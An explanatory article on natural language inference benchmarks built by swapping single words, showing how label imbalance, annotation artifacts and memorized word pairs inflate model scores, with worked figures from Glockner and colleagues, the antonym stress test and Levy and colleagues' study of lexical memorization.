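# How word-swap inference benchmarks can inflate language model scores

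## What word-swap benchmarks test and what an inflated score is

A word-swap benchmark tests language models on pairs of sentences that differ in only one word or short phrase. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. For example, "The soup is cold" does not follow from "The soup is hot", because the two cannot both be true. Researchers use these pairs to test whether a model can draw conclusions from the meanings of words. But a model can often get the right answer from the two swapped words alone, or from patterns that the test's makers left in by accident. Its score is then inflated, meaning that it overstates the model's ability to draw such conclusions.

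### The task and its labels

The general task is natural language inference (NLI). The model reads one sentence, the premise, and judges whether a reader could reasonably infer another, the hypothesis. Most datasets use three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known dataset, the Stanford corpus SNLI, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote three new captions, one for each label. Their instructions used the example "Two dogs are running through a field." If that caption is true, "There are animals outdoors" must also be true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral).

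The two-label version tests only whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, and combines contradiction and neutral into one label, non-entailment. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) uses a dog jumping with a ball in its mouth as the premise. "An animal with a ball" follows from it, while "a cat with a ball" is non-entailment whether it contradicts the premise or describes a different animal somewhere else.

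Anyone building a benchmark with three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) has to decide whether the two sentences in a pair describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the right label is neutral if there may have been two boats. In SNLI, both sentences are taken to describe the same scene, so this pair is a contradiction. Word-swap benchmarks with a contradiction label usually need the same assumption, because without it only broad universal statements could contradict each other.

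### Word relations and WordNet

The swapped pair, meaning the original word and its replacement, usually stands in one of a few relations. Synonyms mean the same thing and antonyms are opposites. A hypernym is a more general word ("bird" for "crow") and a hyponym a more specific one ("crow" for "bird"). Co-hyponyms, such as "cat" and "dog", sit side by side under a shared hypernym. MacCartney and Manning (2009), in *An extended model of natural logic*, worked out which relation between words produces which relation between sentences. In a plain affirmative sentence, and assuming a single event, the results are these:

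| The replacement is a … | Example | Usual label | Label with premise and hypothesis exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| synonym | couch → sofa | entailment | entailment |
| hypernym | crow → bird | entailment | neutral |
| hyponym | bird → crow | neutral | entailment |
| antonym | hot → cold | contradiction | contradiction |
| co-hyponym | cat → dog | contradiction | contradiction |

Hypernyms and hyponyms are the only rows where the order of the sentences matters. An inference that holds in only one direction is a directional entailment, and one that holds in both is symmetric. This distinction applies to verbs as well as nouns. In an example from *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022), "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA", but the reverse fails because John may have gone there for another reason. A model that has only learned that shopping and going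 are related will give the same answer in both directions, which is why datasets such as Levy/Holt include items in both orders.

Most of these pairs come from WordNet, a dictionary database built at Princeton University for use by programs. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes how the database groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning, and links the sets with pointers for antonymy, hypernymy and other relations. In 1995 it had more than 118,000 word forms and 116,000 pointers. The verb counterpart of a hyponym is a troponym, which names a manner of doing something, as "march" names a way of walking. Princeton has since stopped developing WordNet, but volunteers maintain a successor.

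Arranging words by meaning is useful but can cause mistakes. The noun "leaf" has three entries: part of a plant, a sheet of paper, and a hinged section of a table or door. A program has to pick one of these entries before it can replace "leaf", and it can pick the wrong one.

### Why researchers swap a single word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) changed single words in SNLI premises to isolate word knowledge from everything else. They reasoned that when two sentences differ in only one word, a wrong answer most likely has something to do with that word, whereas with ten differences it could come from any of them.

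Word-swap items also take little labor to produce. SNLI took the work of about 2,500 people, while a program using WordNet can generate test items by the thousand. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) describes a collection with 19,705 distinct questions about hypernyms and 28,254 about synonyms. Those are quiz questions rather than sentence pairs, but sentence pairs take similarly little work to generate.

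The third attraction is that the label comes from a rule, so nobody has to annotate each item. For the antonym items in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), a program took sentences from an existing dataset, replaced an adjective or noun with a WordNet antonym, and labelled every resulting pair a contradiction. Three annotators then checked 100 random items, and at least two of them agreed with the label on 86, so roughly one label in seven was doubtful. One of the failures was a sentence about changing the tone of people's voice that ended in a conversational "yes", which the program changed to "no". A model that scored 100% on such a set would be giving the rule's label even where human readers disagreed with it.

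### Templates, artifacts and inflated scores

Some makers of word-swap benchmarks start from existing sentences, as in the stress test. Others write a template, a fixed sentence frame with slots, and fill the slots from word lists. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives an example from football reports, in which a frame with slots for player, team and minute yields "Ivan Rakitic scored for Barcelona in the 4th minute." Templates keep everything constant except the word under test, but they also make the test items repetitive. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents a grammar benchmark with the same one-edit design. Eight frames recur across all 300 pairs that test the form used to address a person, and the paper acknowledges that a model's familiarity with those frames contributes to its score.

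A lexical artifact is a link between particular words and the correct label that comes from how people made or sampled the dataset. SNLI has many. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers who needed a false caption often used a negation, or "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity. Workers who needed a true caption tended to write "animal" or "outdoors", quite possibly because the example in their instructions did. Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which is called a hypothesis-only baseline. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Any model trained on SNLI can still learn these cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not",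 "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

Each item is still correct. Dogs are animals, and a man who is asleep is not playing football. But "animal" appears with entailment so much more often than with the other labels that a guess of entailment based on that word alone is likely to be right.

A score is inflated when it is higher than the model would get using only the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Gururangan and colleagues roughly estimated the inflation by splitting the SNLI test set into items their classifier had labeled correctly without seeing the premise and items it had gotten wrong. One of the strongest models of the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The whole gap can't be attributed to artifacts, because the second group may contain harder sentences. Still, the items that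 a classifier could label without the premise clearly raised the overall score a good deal.

How a model comes to use an artifact depends partly on whether it is fine-tuned on the benchmark or only prompted with it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled items from the benchmark, which changes its weights and can teach it any cues those items contain. In prompting, the tester puts the question into the model's input, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the weights stay the same. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) uses prompting and has the model answer "entailment" or "other".

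### Accuracy and what to compare it with

Accuracy is the share of items a model labels correctly, and it means little without a baseline for comparison. The usual baseline is chance level, the average accuracy of random guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels and 50% with two. A better one is the majority-label baseline, the accuracy of giving every item the most common label.

Chance accuracy and the majority-label baseline are the same when the labels are equally frequent. In the clinical dataset in *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), both are 33.3%, though a hypothesis-only classifier reached 62.6%. Merging labels makes the two figures differ. When Bowman and colleagues converted SNLI to two labels, its majority-label baseline became 66%, and that of SICK, an older and smaller dataset, became 71%. One simple system they ran on SICK, which counted the edits needed to turn one sentence into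 the other, scored 65.4%, well above chance but below the score for answering "non-entailment" every time.

Word-swap sets can be even more unbalanced, because one kind of item is easy to produce in bulk. Of the 8,193 items in the Glockner test set, 7,164 are contradictions, so a program that always answers "contradiction" scores 87.4%.

### Ten antonym items

A toy benchmark makes the problem easy to see. Take the template "The NOUN is ADJECTIVE" and swap the adjective for its antonym in ten sentences:

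- soup: hot → cold
- door: open → closed
- glass: full → empty
- towel: wet → dry
- road: wide → narrow
- bag: heavy → light
- room: bright → dark
- knife: sharp → blunt
- exam: easy → hard
- street: noisy → quiet

The correct label for all ten items is "contradiction", so the rule "antonym means contradiction" scores 100%. It would score the same if only the swapped word pairs were left and the rest of each sentence were deleted. A rule or model that uses only these pairs is a pair-only baseline. In this example, a program that always prints "contradiction" also scores 100%, without checking whether the words are antonyms.

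Suppose the designer adds ten synonym items, such as "The street is noisy" followed by "The street is loud", with the label "entailment". The program that always gives the same answer now gets only ten out of twenty right. The pair rule gets all twenty right once it has one more clause, "synonym means entailment". A perfect score now requires some knowledge of how words are related, but a program can still get one without reading the rest of the sentence.

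Changing the frame lowers the pair rule's score more. "Some of the streets are noisy" and "Some of the streets are quiet" can both be true of the same town, so the label is neutral even though the adjectives are still opposites. If the designer adds ten such items to the original ten, the pair rule gives "contradiction" for all twenty and gets half of them right. But the new set has a new artifact, because every item with "some" is neutral and every item without it is a contradiction. A model fine-tuned on similar items could ignore the adjectives and label each item by whether it contains "some".

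### Three skills behind one score

People who report a word-swap score may mean it to measure any of three abilities. The first is knowing how two words relate, for instance that crows are birds. The second is applying that relation inside a sentence. The third and broadest is reasoning in general.

Applying a relation is a separate skill because the rest of the sentence can change what follows from a swap. MacCartney and Manning give three examples, each pairing a hyponym (the more specific word) with its hypernym (the more general one). "Some parrots talk" entails "Some birds talk", so the inference goes from the specific word to the general one. With "no" it goes the other way, and "No fish talk" entails "No carp talk". With "most" it goes in neither direction, so we can't infer from "Most humans talk" whether most animals talk.

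*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) states this formally. It treats a sentence with a gap as a function *f* and writes *X* ⊑ *Y* when *X* is the more specific term. The context is upward monotone if *X* ⊑ *Y* guarantees that *f*(*X*) entails *f*(*Y*), and downward monotone if it guarantees that *f*(*Y*) entails *f*(*X*). "I did not eat any ___ for breakfast" is downward monotone, so having eaten no fruit entails having eaten no raspberries. The label for items of this type depends on both the word relation and the context, so a test that holds the context fixed measures only the word relation.

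A benchmark can be built to require both skills. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) describes one with 1,476 hypernym and hyponym swaps in ordinary contexts and 1,202 under "not", which reverses the direction of entailment. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". Someone who judged by the swapped pair and overlooked the "not" would get the 1,476 right and the 1,202 wrong, scoring about 55%. Models of that period could have one skill without the other. Rozanova and colleagues examined the internal representations of several popular NLI models with high benchmark scores and found only weak traces of whether a context was upward or downward monotone.

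A word-swap score is even weaker evidence of reasoning in general. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim someone bases on it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only about half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. They advise measuring the components of a composite ability separately, and they say that the step from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" in readings of a popular arithmetic benchmark needs more clarity. The step from antonyms to reasoning is longer. If a model labels the ten toy items correctly because it knows the ten pairs of opposites, its 100% is a sound measure of word knowledge but an inflated measure of reasoning, because the items don't test how it would handle "some" or "not".

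*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the evidence that measurement theory standardly requires for the larger claim. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with scores on unrelated tests. Models that do well on a word-swap benchmark should therefore also do well on quite different tests of reasoning, and their benchmark scores should correlate more strongly with those tests than with a test of geography trivia.

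## Antonym and category swaps: when the swapped pair gives the label away

The best-known word-swap benchmark is the test set that Glockner and colleagues published in 2018. Older NLI systems looked words up in WordNet, while the neural models of the time relied on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words close together when they occur in similar contexts. The neural models still scored well on SNLI, and adding WordNet to one of them gained only 0.6 points. The models may have already learned how words relate, or SNLI's test items may have hardly required that knowledge. Glockner and colleagues used sentence pairs that differ in a single word to help find out which.

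### Building the test set

The premises came from SNLI's own training data. A program picked sentences that contained a word from one of its lists, replaced that word, and adjusted articles and prepositions where necessary. Since the models had already trained on these premises, an unfamiliar premise couldn't explain a wrong answer. However, some premises repeat. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, five items use a premise about a woman cooking Thanksgiving dinner in the kitchen. The hypotheses place her in a courtroom, a prison cell, a classroom, a dining room and a bedroom, and all five are contradictions. Because of this repetition, the set contains far fewer independent tests than its 8,193 items suggest.

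The replacement words came mostly from websites for learners of English, in categories such as colors, drinks, countries and planets. Each word also had to occur in SNLI's training data, though the number of examples ranged from one for "Portugal" to 248,051 for "man". Glockner and colleagues set out to make only entailments (from synonyms and hypernyms) and contradictions (from antonyms and co-hyponyms), but the swaps could also produce neutral items.

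Category lists start to skew the labels toward contradiction. A list of eight planets yields 56 ordered pairs, all contradictions, while the only obvious hypernym is "planet". Synonym pairs don't accumulate as quickly, because each word needs its own synonym.

The program added antonyms from WordNet to these lists if both words were the same part of speech and their embeddings were similar enough. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. The threshold removes antonyms that occur in very different sorts of text, but it can't detect whether two words are opposites in the sense the sentence uses. One item in the Hugging Face copy changes "A small dog is sleeping on the couch" to "A great dog is sleeping on the couch", with the label contradiction. "Great" is the opposite of "small" in "all creatures great and small",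 but a small dog can also be a great dog. Another item replaces "old" with "early" in a description of an old woman looking at the sun.

To filter out nonsense, the program then dropped any sentence in which the new word and its neighbor formed a two-word sequence that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. This was meant to catch cases like replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a caption about Michael Jordan. But the filter only checks adjacent words. "Early women" presumably passed because Wikipedia has many phrases like "early women writers".

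Finally, three crowd workers judged each item by answering three yes/no questions:

- Do the two sentences describe the same event?
- Does the second add new information?
- Is the second incorrect or ungrammatical?

A single "yes" to the last question removed the item, so all three workers must have answered "no" to it for the item about the "early" woman. A "no" to the first question made the item a contradiction. Otherwise it was neutral if the second sentence added information and an entailment if it didn't, with the majority deciding. Under this scheme, an item can be neutral only when the new word is more specific, as when "wine" becomes "champagne". But some items that fit this description weren't labeled neutral. Changing a "small" dog to a "tiny" one was labeled entailment, though not every small dog is tiny.

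Most of the labels are still sound. Glockner and colleagues estimated that people would score 94.1% on the set, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

### Scores from the swapped pair alone

They then trained three neural models on SNLI. Decomposable Attention matches each word with similar words in the other sentence. ESIM does the same but also uses word order. Residual-Stacked-Encoder turns each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two. The table below adds KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, and a program that always answers "contradiction", whose scores can be calculated from the label counts.

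| System | SNLI test set | Glockner set | Glockner set, with MultiNLI added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | – |
| WordNet lookup | – | 85.8% | – |
| Always "contradiction" | 33.0% | 87.4% | – |
| People (estimate) | 87.7% | 94.1% | – |

MultiNLI is a dataset much like SNLI but covers more kinds of text. Adding it to the training data helped, but every neural model without WordNet still scored well below its SNLI result.

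The WordNet lookup is a baseline that uses only the swapped pair of words. It predicts "entailment" if the replacement is a synonym or hypernym of the original word, and "neutral" if it is a hyponym. It predicts "contradiction" if the two words are antonyms or share a hypernym within two steps up the WordNet hierarchy. It labeled every country and planet item correctly, and 98.7% of the color items. It did worst on ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th", at 40.7%.

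Gaps in WordNet probably account for many of the lookup's errors, because it returned "other" whenever it found no relation, and that answer is always wrong. A lookup that returned "contradiction" instead could score up to about 95%, slightly above the estimate for people, while reading only the two swapped words. It would get nearly all of the 7,164 contradictions right, plus the roughly 630 synonym items that the original lookup already got right.

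Glockner and colleagues acknowledged this in their conference slides, where they present the lookup as a sanity check and describe the test set as "solvable using WordNet". That is appropriate for a test of word knowledge, but not for a test of reasoning. KIM scored 83.5% and ESIM 65.6%, which also suggests that word knowledge was most of what the neural models lacked.

### The arithmetic of the labels

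A program that always answers "contradiction" needs no word knowledge, yet it scores 87.4%, missing only the 982 entailments and 47 neutral items. It beats every system in the paper's results table, scoring 1.6 points above the WordNet lookup, 3.9 above KIM and 21.8 above ESIM trained on SNLI. The table does not include this baseline, which is only 6.7 points below the estimate for people.

Glockner and colleagues warned in a footnote that the set's bias toward contradiction makes it unsuitable for training or as a main evaluation set. They said researchers should use it alongside the original SNLI test.

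The neural models couldn't have exploited the imbalance, because they were trained on SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common. So the 87.4% doesn't explain how any of them got its score. It does matter for interpreting a score in the eighties, which a model could reach through good word knowledge or by tending to call any changed word a contradiction.

Reporting accuracy for each label would distinguish those two cases. Always answering "contradiction" scores 100% on contradictions and 0% on the other two labels, an average of 33.3%. That average still has a weakness here, because a third of its weight would come from 47 neutral items.

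### Pairs from training and repeated words

The models' high scores on synonyms, where the correct label is entailment, also appear to be unearned. On the 894 synonym items, ESIM scored 99.7% and Decomposable Attention 97.5%, while the WordNet lookup scored 70.5%. The two models probably hadn't mastered synonyms, since they had trouble with pairs like "Mexico" and "Peru". Glockner and colleagues attribute the high scores to word overlap. The models tend to label two sentences that differ by only one word as entailment, which is correct for synonyms.

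Without the synonym items, the overall scores drop further, to about 46% for Decomposable Attention, 59% for Residual-Stacked-Encoder and 61% for ESIM. The habit that produced the near-perfect synonym scores probably also caused many of the errors on the other items.

On contradictions, the best predictor of success was whether the model had met the pair before. Glockner and colleagues counted how often each original word and its replacement had appeared, in premise and hypothesis respectively, in SNLI training items with the label contradiction. ESIM's accuracy rose steeply with that count:

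| Times the pair occurred in training contradictions | ESIM accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

A model that has seen "man" become "woman" in hundreds of contradictions can learn the label for that pair without learning anything about opposites in general. This is similar to lexical memorization, in which a single word is enough to predict the label. Only the pairs with a count of zero in training test whether ESIM can work out a relation it hasn't been given, and it got two in five of those right.

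Decomposable Attention, which doesn't adjust its embeddings during training, did worse when the swapped words were more similar. Its accuracy was 46.2% on contradicting pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.6, and 20.2% on those above 0.9. "India" and "Malaysia" occur in much the same contexts, so their embeddings are almost as similar as those of synonyms.

Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, found a related weakness by exchanging the two words. They took antonym pairs from SNLI training items and placed each pair in a shared sentence, so that a soccer game occurred at sunset in the premise and at sunrise in the hypothesis. Then they reversed the order. Decomposable Attention scored 95.8% before the exchange and 92.9% after it, but this small drop is little evidence of robustness because the label is contradiction in both orders, so a model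 that gives the same answer for both is not penalized. On the reversed pairs whose new order never occurred in training, Decomposable Attention scored 50.0% and ESIM 57.5%. The same exchange with hypernyms often changes the label, and there ESIM fell from 77.1% to 57.6%.

### The antonym stress test

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues built antonym pairs from MultiNLI, using each premise and each hypothesis as a separate source sentence. They used the Lesk algorithm to guess the sense of an adjective or noun by comparing its dictionary definitions with the surrounding text, then chose an antonym. This gave 1,561 pairs from the genres in MultiNLI's training data ("matched") and 1,734 from other genres ("mismatched").

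Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, left the antonym set out of their main experiments because every item in it has the label "contradiction". Their method fine-tunes a model on a small number of items from a difficult test and checks whether the difficulty goes away. With only one label, the model would learn to give that label every time. It would then score 100% on the antonym set, which is more than people would, while its accuracy on ordinary items fell.

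The six systems that Naik and colleagues tested scored between 3.6% and 36.4%, while random guessing would score 33%. The lowest-scoring system must have consistently preferred the wrong answer. It adds up the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, so changing one word barely alters the sum. Across the systems, about 87% of the errors were wrong predictions of "entailment", which again suggests that the systems relied on word overlap.

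Systems did better on familiar pairs here as well. Naik and colleagues compared the antonym pairs that their best and worst systems both got right (the easy pairs) with those that both got wrong (the hard pairs). They found that 89.8% of the easy pairs had appeared in contradiction examples in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the hard pairs. That gap is smaller than ESIM's results might suggest.

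The kind of opposite mattered too. Of 100 items that both systems got right, 99 had complementary antonyms, where one word applies exactly when the other doesn't, like "alive" and "dead". Of 100 items that both got wrong, 20 had relational opposites, such as "parent" and "child".

The two simplest systems averaged 67% on the MultiNLI examples that annotators had marked as involving antonyms, but neither exceeded 13.2% on the stress test. Naik and colleagues suspect that artifacts in MultiNLI had helped the systems. A crowd worker who writes a false sentence from scratch usually changes more than one word, and each change may be a clue to the label.

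### Later scores

Scores rose sharply with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which are pretrained on large text collections. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, fine-tuned all three on MultiNLI and ran the antonym test. On the matched half, BERT scored 64.6%, RoBERTa 63.9% and XLNet 74.7%. The models had not trained on the stress test, so they hadn't learned from it that every pair has the same label. Aspillaga and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the much larger range of text used in pretraining. A careful reader would agree with only about 86% of the test's labels, so XLNet was closer to the ceiling than its score suggests.

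In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) merged the two benchmarks into one set of about 9,900 items, each labeled entailment or contradiction. ESIM scored 63.2% on this set, BERT-base 85.6%, BERT-large 87.9%, RoBERTa-large 92.4% and XLNet-large 93.4%.

The steady rise in these figures may not show progress toward mastery. The size of the merged set suggests that it combines the Glockner items, minus the neutral ones, with the mismatched half of the antonym test. If so, always answering "contradiction" would score about 90%, higher than both versions of BERT. Based on the creators' checks on the two sets, people would agree with roughly 93% of the labels. That would leave about three points between no skill and human performance, so the set could hardly rank good models.

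A newer model, tasksource's *ModernBERT base nli*, scores above that range. Its model card lists 99% accuracy on both the Glockner set and the merged one. It also lists both among the model's training datasets, although Glockner and colleagues had advised against this. A model that always gave the same answer could not score 99%, so this one must be separating most synonyms from most contradictions. However, it may have learned to do so from the same pairs it was tested on, because the same premises and swaps recur throughout the data and a random split would put them in both the training and test sets. Since people would dispute about 7% of the labels, a model that agrees with 99% of them has learned how the items were made, including the bad antonyms.

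Scores on either set are scarce for the chat models of 2025 and 2026, and recent work on robustness tends to use other data. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI Through Strategic Data Selection*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R on 12 datasets, none of which is a word-swap set. Gemini still learned patterns from SNLI that didn't carry over to harder data: fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI items raised its SNLI accuracy from 82.4% to 92.6% but lowered its average on the six harder test sets from 76.9% to 65.9%.

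Current models very likely know the common antonyms and categories in these benchmarks, but that doesn't show how well they recognize such relations in other formats. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) tests whether models can identify antonyms, hypernyms and holonyms (words for a whole, as "car" is to "wheel") from pairs of dictionary definitions, across 25 language pairs. No large language model reached an overall F1 score above 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Working from definitions in several languages is much harder than comparing "hot" with "cold", so these results don't invalidate high swap scores, but they do mean that 99% on a swap set is weak evidence for a general grasp of word relations.

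### The case for the two benchmarks

Much of this criticism concerns uses that the makers never recommended. Glockner and colleagues offered their set as a complementary test, and Naik and colleagues wanted theirs to supplement existing evaluation. A set can expose a failure without balanced labels or contexts that reverse the usual label. The imbalance could only have raised the score of a model that leaned toward contradiction, so it can't excuse a low score. ESIM matched estimated human accuracy on SNLI but got a third of the Glockner items wrong, although people find those items easier than SNLI's. This was a useful finding in 2018, and SNLI's own test set had not revealed it.

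The cause of the failure is harder to identify. Liu, Schwartz and Smith distinguish a weakness in the training data, which a few more examples can repair, from a weakness in the model itself. ESIM's 98.5% on frequent pairs and the gains of 6 to 14 points from adding MultiNLI both suggest a weakness in the data. Glockner and colleagues accepted that the model could learn word relations from enough examples, but considered this very inefficient because no training set will contain every pair.

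A model might also encode that two words are opposites and still output "entailment" because the rest of the two sentences matches. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce this error in BERT by training it to rely less on word overlap. Its score on the merged set rose from 85.6% to 87.8%, so the repeated words around the swap had caused at least some of its errors.

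## Memorizing one word instead of learning a relation

ESIM did best on contradictions whose swapped pair had appeared in its training data. A classifier can even get most of its score from just one word of the pair. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) showed this for word pairs without a surrounding sentence in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* They called the effect lexical memorization, in which the classifier learns that a certain word in a certain position goes with a certain label.

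*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) illustrates this with the training pairs (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal). The first word entails the second in all three, so a model can fit them perfectly by answering yes whenever the second word is "animal". That rule also gives the right answer for a new pair such as (horse, animal), but the wrong one for (sofa, animal), an example from *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016). A test with few pairs like (sofa, animal) won't expose the mistake.

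Words like "animal" recur because the pairs come from thesauruses. Washio and Kato point out in *Undersampling Improves Hypernymy Prototypicality Learning* that a thesaurus is shaped roughly like a tree, so a general word has many hyponyms but a specific word has only one or a few hypernyms. In one dataset drawn from WordNet, the most common hypernym occurs in 60 pairs and the most common hyponym in 4. When Washio and Kato added training pairs containing the ten most common hypernyms, their classifiers missed more of the true test pairs.

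### Scores from the second word

The classifiers that Levy and colleagues studied take a pair of words (*x*, *y*) and decide whether *x* entails *y*. They represent each word as a vector that records its contexts in Wikipedia. The researchers built the classifiers' inputs in four ways: placing one vector after the other (concatenation), subtracting *x* from *y*, using only *x*, and using only *y*. They then trained logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs), two standard methods for yes/no decisions, on these inputs.

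They used five datasets. The largest, BLESS, has 14,547 pairs, of which 1,337 are true hypernym pairs. The false ones match a word with one of its parts, a co-hyponym or a random noun. Baroni 2012 also has hypernym pairs, but its false pairs come from shuffling the true ones. The other three cover broader kinds of entailment, such as from "coat" to "warmth".

The first experiment split each dataset at random, so the same words could occur in training and test. One classifier received only the identity of the second word, as an arbitrary code that doesn't show whether two words are similar, so it could only memorize. On BLESS it reached an F1 of .960. (F1 combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are true, with recall, the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts.) Adding the word vectors left the score at .960.

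Levy and colleagues then used a lexical split. They divided the vocabulary into training words and test words and discarded every pair that mixed the two, about half of each dataset. The best BLESS score fell to .665, and a classifier given only the second word's vector scored .637.

| Dataset | Random split, identity of second word | Random split, word vectors added | Lexical split, best classifier | Lexical split, second word only | Accepting every pair |
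|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | .960 | .960 | .665 | .637 | .168 |
| Levy 2014 | .302 | .370 | .324 | .324 | .140 |
| Baroni 2012 | .638 | .802 | .774 | .663 | .667 |
| Turney 2014 | .644 | .747 | .696 | .649 | .704 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | .346 | .437 | .408 | .375 | .461 |

The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the F1 of a program that accepts every pair. It is calculated from the share of true pairs in each full dataset, so it is approximate for the test portions. On Turney 2014 and Kotlerman 2010, neither classifier beats this program, so their similar scores in the two lexical-split columns may only mean that neither learned much. BLESS and Levy 2014 are better evidence, because there the second word alone scores far above the program and matches or nearly matches the best classifier.

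In Baroni 2012, shuffling puts every category word in both true and false pairs. The second word therefore predicts the label poorly, and a model that uses only that word scores about the same as one that labels every pair true.

Two earlier papers had reported the problem. Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, replaced the word vectors with random numbers, and accuracy on their BLESS hypernym data, over 95%, did not change significantly. When they removed every training pair that shared a word with the test data, the random vectors scored no higher than 52%. Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, found that a classifier's accuracy on concatenated vectors dropped from .98 to .76 when they kept test words out of training. Both papers used this safeguard before the problem had a name. Levy and colleagues added a test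 of what the classifiers had learned instead of the relation, and explained the result in terms of the classifiers' mathematics.

### Mismatched pairs

They hypothesized that the classifiers learn whether *y* is a "prototypical hypernym", a word that looks like the name of a category, regardless of *x*. To test this, they recombined the first and second words of the true pairs in the test data, leaving out any combination already on the list of true pairs. This produces pairs like (banana, animal). A classifier that had learned the relation would reject nearly all of them.

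The classifiers accepted them almost as often as the true pairs. Match error is the share of mismatched pairs that a classifier accepts, and across all the datasets and configurations the fitted line was

match error = 0.935 × recall.

A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would thus accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. The real error rate is probably a little lower, since recombining can produce a true pair by accident. For example, if the list contains (cat, animal) and (dog, mammal), one of the "mismatches" is (cat, mammal).

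This test followed the lexical split, so classifiers tested on "animal" had never seen it in training and must have recognized it as a category word from its vector. Many of the features with the most weight came from phrases like "animals such as cats" and "animals including cats", which suggests that the classifiers relied on words like "such" and "including" that tend to follow the name of a category.

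### The missing comparison

An SVM scores a new pair by comparing it with pairs from training. The function that makes the comparison is the kernel. For a new pair (*x*, *y*), a training pair (*x*′, *y*′) and concatenated vectors, the linear kernel is

*K* = *x*·*x*′ + *y*·*y*′.

The vectors all have length 1, so each dot product is the cosine similarity of two words. Suppose the new pair is (banana, animal) and the training pair is (dog, animal). The first term is the similarity of "banana" and "dog", which is low. The second is 1 because both pairs have "animal" as their second word. Neither term compares "banana" with "animal", which would require *x*·*y*.

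The SVM adds up these values over its training pairs, counting true pairs positively and false pairs negatively. The sum still separates into a part that depends only on the first word and a part that depends only on the second:

score(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*) + constant.

It follows that

score(cat, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(cat, fruit) + score(banana, animal),

because both sides add up the same four word scores. If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive, so at least one of the false pairs must also have a positive score. No amount of training data can change this. Roller and Erk derive the same separation for linear classifiers in general, which include logistic regression.

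Subtracting the vectors doesn't help, because the kernel still lacks *x*·*y*. Subtraction only adds two terms, −*x*·*y*′ and −*y*·*x*′, which lower the score when the first word of one pair resembles the second word of the other.

Levy and colleagues say that polynomial kernels have the same flaw, but the algebra supports this claim less decisively. Squaring the linear kernel produces the product of *x*·*x*′ and *y*·*y*′, which is large only when the new pair resembles a training pair in both positions. The equation above therefore doesn't constrain a quadratic SVM, and the evidence that it has the flaw comes from the mismatch test.

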